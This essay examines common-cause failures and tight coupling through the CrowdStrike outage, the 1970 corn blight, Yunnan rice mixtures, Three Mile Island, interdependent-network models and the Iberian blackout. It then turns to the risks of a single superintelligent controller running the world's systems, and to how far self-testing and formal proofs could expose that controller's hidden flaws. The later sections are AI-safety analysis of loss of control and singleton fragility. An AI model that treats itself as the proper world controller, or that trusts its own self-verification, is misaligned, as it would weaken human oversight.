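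CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had existed since February. The definition of a new type of rule listed 21 values to check, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the early rules accepted anything in the 21st place, so Falcon never looked there. On 19 July the company released a rule that required a particular value in that place. When Falcon tried to check it, it read past the end of its list into other memory and crashed Windows.

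Several checks had missed the mismatch. The automated tests, like the early rules, accepted anything in the 21st place. A separate program, the validator, examined each new rule before release, but it was also built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. It therefore shared the error, as a second programming team would if it worked from the same mistaken specification.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024). The file reached only Windows machines that were online during those 78 minutes and running a recent version of Falcon. A business whose backup computers met those conditions could lose them along with its main ones, just as Ariane 5 lost both its guidance units.

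Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 percent of the total. The disruption was disproportionate because many of those machines belonged to companies that run critical services. The update did not affect Apple or Linux computers, or Windows machines that did not run Falcon, had an older version of it, or were offline at the time.

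Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so a machine could crash again before it received a correction. The remedy, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, was to start each machine in safe mode and delete the file. Safe mode is a reduced form of Windows that leaves out most added software, so people could get into the computer without loading Falcon.

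Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers, published instructions and scripts, and worked with Amazon and Google on the most effective repairs. This work relied on people and computers that the fault had not affected. By 29 July, the number of Windows machines running Falcon was back to about 99 percent of its level before the update. That number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so the recovery was practically complete.

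CrowdStrike sent the faulty update to everyone at once. It has since introduced staged release, in which an update goes first to a small group of machines and then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. If the first group had contained 1% of the machines that crashed, and engineers had noticed the crashes before going further, the update would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

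Staged release works well for faults that appear quickly. It would not have exposed the original mismatch in February, because no rule used the 21st place then. By July the fault was already on millions of machines, and most of their owners had no reason to suspect it.

### One gene in most of the corn

Seed companies produce hybrid corn by crossing two lines. To stop the female parents from pollinating themselves, workers used to pull off the tassels, which produce the pollen. From the early 1960s, companies widely used a cheaper method based on Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and plants with the Texas type produce no viable pollen. Plants inherit cytoplasm from their mother, so the hybrids had the Texas type too. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* puts the share of the 1970 crop with this cytoplasm at 85 to 90 percent.

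The gene that prevented pollen from forming also made the plants susceptible to a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. According to the National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity*, this gave many varieties the same weakness. A farmer who planted several hybrids to spread the risk could have had the same susceptible cytoplasm in every field.

There were warnings before the epidemic. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the discovery of the new race to 1961, in the Philippines. Researchers in Wisconsin also found the weakness while studying a different disease. According to *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (UW–Madison Plant Pathology, 2025), female plants in breeding fields were badly blighted while the males beside them had little damage. Two researchers then planted lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm, and only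 those with the Texas type were susceptible.

The 1970 epidemic took months to cross the country. The fungus spread through the southeastern states between late February and June, then the wind carried its spores to the Corn Belt, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario. Some farmers lost nearly their whole crop. National production was about 700 million bushels below the original forecast of 4.8 billion, a loss of about 15 percent, though Bauer notes that drought accounted for part of this. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) gives a similar figure of 16 percent, worth about $8 billion today.

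If the fungus had destroyed every susceptible plant in 1970, 85 to 90 percent of the corn crop would have been lost. The small resistant part of the crop can't explain why the actual loss was so much lower. Most of the corn shared the same weakness, but it grew in different conditions. An epidemic needs suitable weather, and drought held the fungus back in the western Corn Belt. Infection late in the season also does little harm, because the corn is nearly mature by then.

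After the epidemic, seed companies abandoned Texas cytoplasm and went back to removing tassels. They could do so because they still had lines with normal cytoplasm and knew how to produce seed without it. But Bauer considers the weather, rather than the new seed, the main reason for the good harvest of 1971. In most regions, growers planted only 5 to 20 percent more resistant seed than originally expected, and the fungus survived the winter and appeared earlier than in 1970. A warm, dry spring allowed early planting, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July slowed the fungus. In late August, about 55 percent of the acreage in the Corn Belt test area had slight or mild infection, and only about 5 percent had severe infection.

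Bruns treats the epidemic as a warning never to make a crop so genetically uniform again. Balint-Kurti and Pataky see it more as bad luck following a useful advance than as a grievous error by the industry. They have a point, since seed companies did not know about the weakness when they adopted the cytoplasm. But although luck determined whether a fungus would appear that could exploit the weakness, most of the crop was at risk because it carried the same cytoplasm.

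### Mixed rows of rice in Yunnan

Neither the update nor the epidemic had a control group, so it is hard to say how much a different mix of designs would have helped. A field experiment in Yunnan, China, tested this directly. Zhu Youyong and colleagues describe it in a chapter of Mew, Borromeo and Hardy's *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (2001).

The disease was rice blast, also caused by a fungus. Local varieties of glutinous (sticky) rice were highly susceptible, while the hybrid rice that farmers grew alongside them was generally resistant. In 1997 the researchers tried planting different varieties in neighbouring fields, each about a fifteenth of a hectare, but the susceptible varieties still suffered severe disease. Farmers nearby instead planted one row of sticky rice between every four rows of the hybrid, drawing on a practice that some of them had followed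 since about 1983.

In 1998 the researchers extended this pattern to all 812 hectares of rice in five townships. At 15 sites they divided a field into three plots, one with the mixture and one with each variety alone, and compared how badly blast damaged the panicles, the branching heads that bear the grain. Damage to the sticky rice was 94 to 99 percent less severe in the mixture than where it grew alone. For the resistant hybrid, damage was 1 to 25 percent less severe in the mixture.

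The researchers repeated the experiment in 1999 on 3,342 hectares in ten townships, with similar results for the sticky rice. Damage to the hybrid was 59 percent lower on average in the mixture. Nobody needed to spray the leaves against blast that year. The mixed fields produced 826 to 917 kilograms more rice per hectare than fields of the hybrid alone, because farmers had added the rows of sticky rice without removing any of the hybrid.

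Mixing varieties works partly because many of the spores released by a sticky plant land on hybrid plants they can't infect, which slows the spread of the disease. The failed trial with neighbouring fields suggests that the varieties have to grow close together. If every plant in a field is susceptible, the fungus can destroy that field even if the next one has a different variety.

The mixed plots contained far fewer sticky plants than the plots of sticky rice alone, and thinly planted rice might have less disease even without resistant neighbours. A plot with the same widely spaced rows of sticky rice and nothing between them would have separated the effect of spacing from that of the resistant plants. Without one, the mechanism is less certain, though this hardly matters to a farmer.

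Later trials also found a benefit, though its size varied. *Rice Varieties Intercropping Induced Soil Metabolic and Microbial Recruiting* (2024) tested one of the original pairs of varieties. The sticky rice had a disease score of 6.36 when it grew alone and 1.97 in the mixture, a reduction of 69 percent. The hybrid showed no significant change. In a wheat trial, *Mix and manage* (2024), mixtures that included a highly resistant variety reduced a similar score by 35 to 77 percent.

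All these mixtures included a variety that could resist the disease. But a population can be diverse in most respects and still have no protection against a particular threat. The American chestnut was genetically varied, but nearly all the trees were susceptible to chestnut blight, and the fungus virtually destroyed the species. The National Academies call such cases unusual.

### The argument over software monoculture

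In *CyberInsecurity*, seven security experts similarly argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products endangered computer security (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They reasoned that when one system in a monoculture is vulnerable, all of them are, as summarised in LWN's *Monopolies and security*. One of their proposals was to force Microsoft to make its Office programs available for Linux and other operating systems.

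The report's technical argument does not depend on who paid for it, although Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* suggested that publication by a computer industry association might have undermined the authors' independence. The more interesting objections concern the drawbacks of diversity.

The computer scientists Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider replied in 2009 that uniform systems are easier to configure and defend. Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 report, came to a similar view in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He quoted advice attributed to Mark Twain to put all the eggs in one basket and "then guard that basket", which is the opposite of Bostrom's warning. He wrote that running two operating systems takes more money and expertise than running one, and he judged one system secured by experts to be far safer than two set up by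 less expert staff.

Schneier also objected that two operating systems were little better than one, whereas potatoes in South America owe their diversity to hundreds of varieties. He argued that a mixed network is less secure because an attacker can get in through whichever component is weakest. Both objections also appear in *Software Monoculture*, a version of the essay.

Whether the last objection is right depends on which outcome a company fears most. Suppose each operating system has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker finds this year, and that flaws in different systems are independent. A company that uses one system has a 10 percent chance of losing every computer. If it splits its computers evenly between two systems, the chance of losing at least half rises to 19 percent, but the chance of losing all of them falls to 1 percent. Splitting is therefore worse for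 a company whose secrets are on every machine, but better for one that could rebuild from the surviving half. Real systems share some flaws, so the chance of losing everything would be higher than 1 percent.

The Yunnan trials show that two varieties can be much better than one. But a fungus has to spread from plant to plant, whereas an attacker on the internet can often reach every computer directly, so resistant neighbours protect computers less than they protect plants. Some uniformity is also unavoidable in a network because, as Schneier pointed out, computers that communicate have to use the same protocols.

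During the CrowdStrike outage, computers that didn't run Windows kept working, as Geer and colleagues would have expected. But uniformity also made the repair easier, because engineers had only one fault to diagnose, the company could stop the spread by withdrawing one file, and the same instructions worked on millions of machines.

The outage is harder to reconcile with the advice to rely on one design and defend it well, because Falcon was part of the defence. Experts had written it, and companies had installed it to protect their most important computers. If all copies of a design share the same defence, a fault in that defence can affect them all.

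### Coincidence or common cause?

The CrowdStrike crashes had a single cause, but failures can happen close together without sharing one. If a bank, an airline, a telephone company and two government agencies all lost their computer systems in the same week, many people would suspect one bug or one attacker.

Chance alone produces clusters like this. If large outages happened independently at an average rate of one a week, about one year in six would include a calendar week with five or more. The real rate depends on what counts as large, and people usually decide that after noticing the cluster.

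The five outages could also be indirectly connected. Patches sometimes cause failures, so if organisations everywhere were hurrying to patch their software, outages could become more frequent without any two sharing a fault.

Finding the mechanism gives better evidence of a common cause. The Wisconsin researchers compared plants that differed only in their cytoplasm, and CrowdStrike's engineers could trace the crash from one file to one faulty memory read.

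### What the repairs depended on

In both the corn epidemic and the CrowdStrike outage, people recovered by using existing alternatives that did not share the fault. Seed companies had lines with normal cytoplasm, and computer owners had safe mode. These alternatives had survived partly by luck. Producing hybrid seed from normal lines meant removing tassels by hand, a more expensive method that the industry had been giving up for years. If Texas cytoplasm had replaced every other line, the companies would have had nothing to return to. A single controller could keep old designs working as a precaution, but they would look like waste in years when nobody needed them.

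The alternatives also needed time to take effect. Seed companies could not replace a whole country's seed in one winter, but they had another season because the 1971 epidemic was mild. Repairing the computers took days, and in that time the affected businesses could still buy food, use electricity and telephone an engineer.

These failures each affected only a small part of the world. The blight, together with drought, cost one country about 15 percent of one crop. For every Windows machine that CrowdStrike's update crashed, about a hundred others kept running. The record is also bound to favor recoveries, since a failure that nobody could recover from would leave nobody to write about it. If a flaw in a world controller stopped food, power and communications everywhere, people would need all three to fix it.

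## How does tight coupling spread a local fault?

Food, power and communications depend on one another, so a breakdown in one can stop the others even if they share no design flaw. In a long power cut, filling stations cannot pump diesel, so lorries run out of fuel and stop delivering food. Using several makes of lorry instead of one would not help, because they would all need diesel.

### Three Mile Island

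The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects many others, with little slack or time to intervene. Complexity lets small failures combine unexpectedly, and tight coupling lets their combined effects spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because the system's properties make them inevitable, even if they are rare.

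Perrow's main example was the accident of 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant had two loops of water. The primary loop carried heat from the reactor core to the secondary loop, where the water turned to steam and drove the turbine. Ohio University's *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's account, traces the accident to about a cup of water that leaked from a seal in the equipment for cleaning the secondary water. The leak probably caused a false signal that stopped the secondary pumps. Emergency pumps started, but valves that maintenance workers had closed two days earlier blocked the flow. A repair tag hung over one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators.

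The reactor shut down automatically, but a core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Pressure rose in the primary loop, and a relief valve opened to let some water out. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut. All this happened within thirteen seconds.

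The high water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure in the primary loop, misled the operators, because the loop as a whole was draining. Their procedures warned against letting the pressurizer fill up, so they cut back the emergency water supply. At one stage, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, more than 800 gallons a minute were leaving the loop and only 50 were entering it. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and part of the core melted.

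Perrow counted four failures: the loss of the secondary pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. They had different causes, and the plant could have withstood any one of them alone. But the closed valves were themselves a common-cause failure. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) records that both backup water supplies were shut off when the accident began. An accident can therefore involve both a shared cause and a chain of different failures.

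Perrow thought that adding safety devices, the usual response to an accident, could make the next one more likely by making the system more complex. Engineers had installed zirconium inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 a piece of it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Perrow's theory explains how small faults become large accidents better than it predicts how often they will. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years, and Chernobyl followed in 1986. But Perrow (2012) explained in *Getting to Catastrophe* that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident, because the people in charge had not tried hard to be safe. His forecast therefore came true for a different reason than the one his theory gave. Excluding such accidents also makes the theory difficult to test, since investigators of a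 large accident can usually find somebody who neglected safety.

### Who should decide in an emergency?

Perrow thought complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of organisation, so an organisation suited to one will tend to handle the other badly. If nobody can foresee how failures will combine, the people on the spot need the freedom to act on what they see. But if each action affects everyone else within seconds, somebody at the centre has to coordinate those actions.

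Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karl Weick and other researchers on what they call high-reliability organisations replied that some organisations manage both. They studied American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others. A carrier has a strict chain of command, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. The researchers attributed these organisations' good records to leaders who put safety first, constant training, learning from near misses, and plenty of redundancy.

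Nancy Leveson, co-author of the missile-program experiment, rejects much of this reply. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the organisations in these studies were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited how the sectors interact and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. The sailor is also free only to abort a landing, which is usually safe, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island did great harm by reducing a flow of water.

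In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the record of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls, though no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and raised a sabotage alarm linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better, though decades without an accidental nuclear explosion are some evidence for the high-reliability school.

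Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was right about the danger but too pessimistic about the remedies, because the only one he seriously considered was redundancy. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, simplify a design, loosen the links between its parts or install interlocks that block unsafe actions. They can do this without predicting every accident, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship.

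They also criticise both schools for assuming that accidents begin with a broken part. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during its descent in 1999, the movement produced a signal that the software registered as touchdown. The software then shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as specified, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

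### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues showed mathematically how much more fragile this mutual dependence makes both networks (*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, 2009; published in *Nature*, 2010).

The model has two networks with the same number of nodes. Each node is paired at random with a node in the other network and stops working if its partner does. A node also stops working if it is cut off from the main cluster of its own network. Suppose one network consists of power stations and the other of computers, and an accident destroys some of the power stations. Their partner computers fail, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. Those computers' partner power stations then fail, which cuts off more power stations, and so on until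 no more nodes fail or none are left.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the original accident, k the average number of links per node, and P the share still working at the end. For a single network,

P = p(1 − e^(−kP)),

where the expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working cluster. In a pair of networks, a node and its partner both need such a link, so the chance is squared:

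P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

The table gives the results for networks with an average of four links per node.

| Nodes destroyed at first | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and disappears only when the accident destroys 75 percent of its nodes. The pair looks only slightly weaker at first, but it collapses at about 39 percent. Just before that point, nearly a third of its nodes still work, so an engineer who tested the pair with small accidents would have little warning that it was close to collapse.

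Highly connected hubs usually help a single network survive random damage, but they are a weakness in a pair of interdependent networks, because a hub in one network may depend on a node with very few links in the other.

The model makes the harsh assumption that every node depends on exactly one partner, chosen at random, and has no battery, spare or repair crew. A link between the networks can therefore only do harm, whereas real power grids connect to each other partly to share power in an emergency.

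*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models how overload spreads within and between linked networks. A node that exceeds its load limit passes load to its neighbours, which may then exceed their own limits. A second network can take some of the first network's excess load, but it can also pass its own excess to the first.

When the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from one in 2,000 to about one in 13, the chance of a cascade affecting more than half of a network fell by 70 percent. Beyond that point, more links made large cascades more likely, partly because each network could pass more failures to the other and partly because the combined system carried more load. Links that protected one network could also worsen the largest cascades across both networks. Two grid owners who each wanted to protect their own customers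 might therefore build more links than would be best for everyone.

A network had the fewest small cascades when it was isolated, but large cascades were then more common. Brummitt and colleagues compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which leaves more fuel for a big one.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours. According to the Digital Substation website, the grid had passed its standard safety calculations that morning, so it should have survived the loss of any single component.

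A panel of 49 experts spent almost a year on the official investigation. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel found no single cause, but a local problem of excessive voltage that escalated very quickly. Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the lines and the equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

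Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how the voltage rose before the blackout. In the preceding half hour, power on the European grid twice began to swing back and forth. The operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. They had also switched off some shunt reactors while the voltage was low. Just after 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, so they absorbed less and the voltage rose further.

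Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada did so, which took 355 megawatts off the grid. Nineteen seconds later, plants near Badajoz disconnected, removing another 727 megawatts, and over the next two seconds the grid lost 928 more across several provinces. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at neighbouring plants. By 12:33:24 the last link to France had disconnected.

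The Iberian blackout spread as plants disconnected to protect their own equipment, which made sense for each plant but was disastrous for the grid. Cascades on power grids more often spread through overloaded lines, as *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) points out.

About 42 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was still unused at 12:32, but staff had to switch the reactors on by hand and did not have time. Automatic defences disconnected customers as intended, but they were designed mainly for too little generation, and disconnecting customers could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. The Sun reported that the chair of ENTSO-E's board said even doubling the connections to other countries would not have prevented the blackout. Brummitt and colleagues' model assumes that neighbours can absorb the excess, but here the excess was voltage inside Spain.

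The blackout has much in common with Perrow's normal accidents, but it also supports Leveson's more hopeful view. Some generators disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some large conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have. The panel's remedies include automatic shunt reactors, a wider safety margin and plants that respond to voltage, all of which engineers already know how to implement. Shared design also mattered, because hundreds of megawatts of wind and solar power followed the same rule and so responded in the same unhelpful way.

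The cascade stopped near the French border because the connecting lines disconnected when the peninsula fell out of step with the rest of the continent. Other countries were little affected. France and Morocco then supplied power to help restart the Spanish grid. Several Spanish regions tried to restart on their own but failed, and had to wait for help from their neighbours. Voice communication failures at power plants and local grid companies slowed the restart, which is broadly consistent with the model of interdependent networks.

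### One controller for energy, finance, logistics and defence

A singleton might run all these systems together. The complexity researcher Dirk Helbing, quoted by Public Radio East (2013), believes that links between different kinds of systems, such as energy, food and finance, create even higher risks than links within one kind. But a superintelligence would lack some of the limitations that made Perrow pessimistic about human operators.

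A superintelligence would be much harder to mislead than human operators. At Three Mile Island, the operators had readings inconsistent with a closed relief valve, but they could not make sense of them in time. A superintelligence could probably have worked out within seconds that the valve was open. It could also keep track of millions of rooftop solar panels, which the Spanish grid operators could neither see nor control.

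A single controller might largely escape Perrow's dilemma over whether control should be central or local. It could run a copy of itself at every power station, each with a view of the whole grid, and so combine local speed with central coordination. If the copies lost contact, each could still make a good guess at what the others would do, but they would also make the same mistakes.

Thinking faster is a limited defence against a spreading fault. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, any of which can fail. A superintelligence would improve deciding the most. In the Spanish blackout, it would still have needed shunt reactors that it could switch on in seconds. Without them, it might have understood the blackout better than anyone else but been unable to stop it.

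The controller could also tighten coupling by removing slack. Suppose hospitals keep ten days of medicine in stock because deliveries are unreliable. A controller that made deliveries almost perfectly reliable might cut the stock to one day and spend the savings on something useful. A fault that stopped deliveries for three days would have done no harm before, but now the hospitals would run out because the repair would take longer than the stock lasts.

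A single controller is also dangerous because it can act everywhere at once. If separate grid operators misread a new kind of disturbance, some will react sooner than others and a few may do nothing, so the first bad results can warn the rest. A single controller might give every grid the same wrong order in the same second. It could try its orders in one region first, as CrowdStrike now does with its updates, but in an emergency it would have little time to wait for the result. If it also ran defence, a false alarm in one system could set off a military response before anyone had found the cause.

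A singleton does not have to be tightly coupled. Perrow recommended building systems out of modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the next, and a single decision-maker could require this. It could divide the world's power grids into sections, as air traffic control divides the sky. It might even do this better than separate owners, who in Brummitt and colleagues' model have reason to build links that protect their own grids but harm the system as a whole. The danger depends on how much efficiency the controller would give up to guard against failures it had never seen.

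### Manheim's fragile world

The tendency to give up slack for efficiency is much older than AI. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim suggests that it could eventually destroy civilization. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse will be almost certain.

He starts from a simple calculation. If a system needs all of its N components, and component i fails independently with probability F_i, the system fails with probability

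1 − ∏(1 − F_i).

If a farm needs 100 different suppliers and each fails one year in a hundred, at least one will fail in 63 percent of years. Traditional farms needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from their neighbours. Modern farms may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, which can fail for every farm at once.

For a collapse to happen, people would also have to be unable to go back to simpler methods, perhaps because they had scrapped the old machines and forgotten how to use them. Failures would have to be rare enough for systems to grow far too complex for anyone to maintain or replace. And the failures would have to spread from system to system or share a single cause. Car makers discovered such a cause in 2011, when the tsunami in Japan shut a pigment factory. They had tried to spread their risks, but all their suppliers of metallic paint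 bought pigment from that factory.

Manheim supports each condition with examples, which make the hypothesis plausible but cannot show that collapse is inevitable. The claim that collapse "approaches certainty" is also weaker than it seems, because the same is true of any steady risk that lasts long enough. At a constant risk of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of collapse within 10,000 years is 63 percent, even if nothing becomes more fragile. Manheim's distinctive claim is that the yearly risk will rise, though he thinks it is probably not yet critical. He also accepts that computer networks are a counterexample of sorts, since engineers designed them to survive the failure of their parts.

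A singleton would weaken one of his main reasons for expecting fragility to grow. The most a company can lose is its own existence, however much damage its collapse does to everyone else, so it spends less on resilience than would be best for society. A controller responsible for the whole world could not leave the damage to others. If it cared about the people in its domain, it would have good reason to pay for spare capacity that no company would buy.

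Manheim also worries that moderate spending on safety will make failures less frequent without removing the underlying risk, so that systems grow more complex and interconnected before the next failure. A competent controller could make this worse. Small failures reveal weaknesses, and a controller that prevented all of them could go without a warning for a very long time.

Manheim's hypothesis also assumes that fragility is hard to identify. He accepts that being able to foresee how a system would fail would refute the hypothesis, because people could then add the specific backup it needed. A superintelligence might foresee far more failures than human engineers do. But Manheim notes that systems built to survive expected faults are often fragile to unexpected ones, so the controller's safety would still depend on the faults it did not foresee.

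## Which of its own flaws could a superintelligence find?

A superintelligence could search for its own faults before they did damage, with better tools than any human engineer has had and good reason to use them. If it removed every dangerous flaw in time, the argument against a single controller would fail, because its first premise is that the controller has a hidden flaw.

### The case for self-correction

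A machine, unlike a person, can copy itself and try out a decision on the copy first. It could examine the program that runs it and the numbers that store what it has learned. It could give each of a thousand copies a different simulated famine or war and see which ones blundered. It could also alter one part of a copy and measure what changed, and prove mathematically that some of its programs always behave as they should.

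A superintelligence would have a reason to look for its own flaws almost whatever its goals were. Whether it aimed to feed the world for ten thousand years or only to build telescopes, it would need to find a bug that would halt its work in year 300. It would also have time to look, because with no rivals it could delay a risky change until testing was finished. Removing flaws from its reasoning might make it better at finding others.

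This is a good argument, but its force depends on how many of the flaws the search can reach. Suppose that a fraction u of the controller's flaws are of a kind that its methods can't detect, and that every year it finds half of the others that remain. The share of flaws left after t years is

(1 − u)/2^t + u.

After ten years, fewer than one in 1,000 of the detectable flaws are left. But if u is 1 percent, the total never falls below 1 percent. Extra years of searching shrink the first term but not the second, as extra pumps do in the beta-factor model.

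Flaws differ in what it takes to find them.

| Kind of flaw | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | A program reads past the end of a list and crashes | Read the code, run it on many inputs, or prove that it can't crash |
| Breach of a stated specification | A compressed file comes back different from the original | Compare results with the specification, or prove that they always agree |
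| Poor calibration | Only 70 percent of the harvests forecast with 90 percent confidence succeed | Compare many forecasts with what happened |
| Habit that appears only under certain inputs | Judgment is sound except when two rare conditions coincide | Hit on the right input, or find the mechanism inside the system |

Coding errors that crash a program are the easiest to find, because the crash reveals them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers a harder kind, where software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. An online shop that lets a customer use the same voucher twice still runs smoothly, so automated detectors rarely notice the bug. Whoever looks for it has to work out the rule first. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best.

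Checking calibration requires outcomes. If a controller makes 10,000 forecasts with 99 percent confidence, about 100 should be wrong, and 300 errors would show overconfidence. But this method can't test a claim that some policy has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, quoted by Jack Clark, consider a confident wrong number worse than honest uncertainty because the people who rely on the number can't tell that it is wrong.

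A superintelligence would need about three trillion random tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behavior that appears on one input in a trillion. It might manage that many, but not the number needed for a behavior that appears on one input in 10^30. To find that behavior, it would have to find the mechanism that causes it. A mistake in the specification itself might go undetected by both methods.

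### What a formal proof establishes

A test checks one input at a time, while a proof can cover all of them at once. To prove something about a program, engineers write a specification in mathematical notation and a model of how the computer carries out each instruction. The prover, which can be a person or an AI, then writes a chain of deductions leading from the model to the specification. A separate program, the proof checker, examines every step. The result has the form

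for every input that meets assumption A, the modelled program's behaviour meets specification S.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately. This partly answers the worry that a flawed controller would use flawed reasoning to clear itself, since the checker would reject the controller's invalid proofs too.

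AI has also removed much of the labour of writing computer-checked proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a project to do the same, which they expected to take years.

In October 2026 Anthropic applied this ability to ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Experts had once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4.

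Google's OSS-Fuzz project was already testing these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. Anthropic and Theorem turned the existing tests into formal specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the test program exits normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The number of possible inputs under that limit has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could have shown this.

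The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). During the work, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write outside the memory set aside for them.

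The guarantee applies only to code compiled for one type of processor, RISC-V, in a modelled Linux environment, and only to the parts of each library that the test programs use. It also does not establish that the output is correct, since a program that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy the theorem. Claude also proved a more demanding property of the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format, that it conforms to the published standard.

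A proof also depends on its assumptions. Suppose the Ariane engineers had tried to prove that the number related to horizontal velocity would never exceed 32,767. The attempt would have failed and exposed the mistake if they had assumed the Ariane 5 trajectory, but with the Ariane 4 trajectory, the checker would have accepted the proof and the rocket would still have broken up.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging protocol Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people still have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor on which the proof rests. Checking 26,000 lines is far easier than checking millions, though a mistake in those lines could mean the theorem doesn't apply to the real software.

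A proof can also depend on software or assumptions that contain mistakes. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified zlib program and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needed to run. In a review of another proof, the Ethereum Foundation lists several assumptions, including that the checker's core is correct and that the authors translated the official processor specification correctly. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) is part of a series reporting vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from a company known for formal verification. Such bugs need not mean that any proof was wrong, because a library can mix verified and unverified code, but a user told only that the library was "verified" could easily expect too much.

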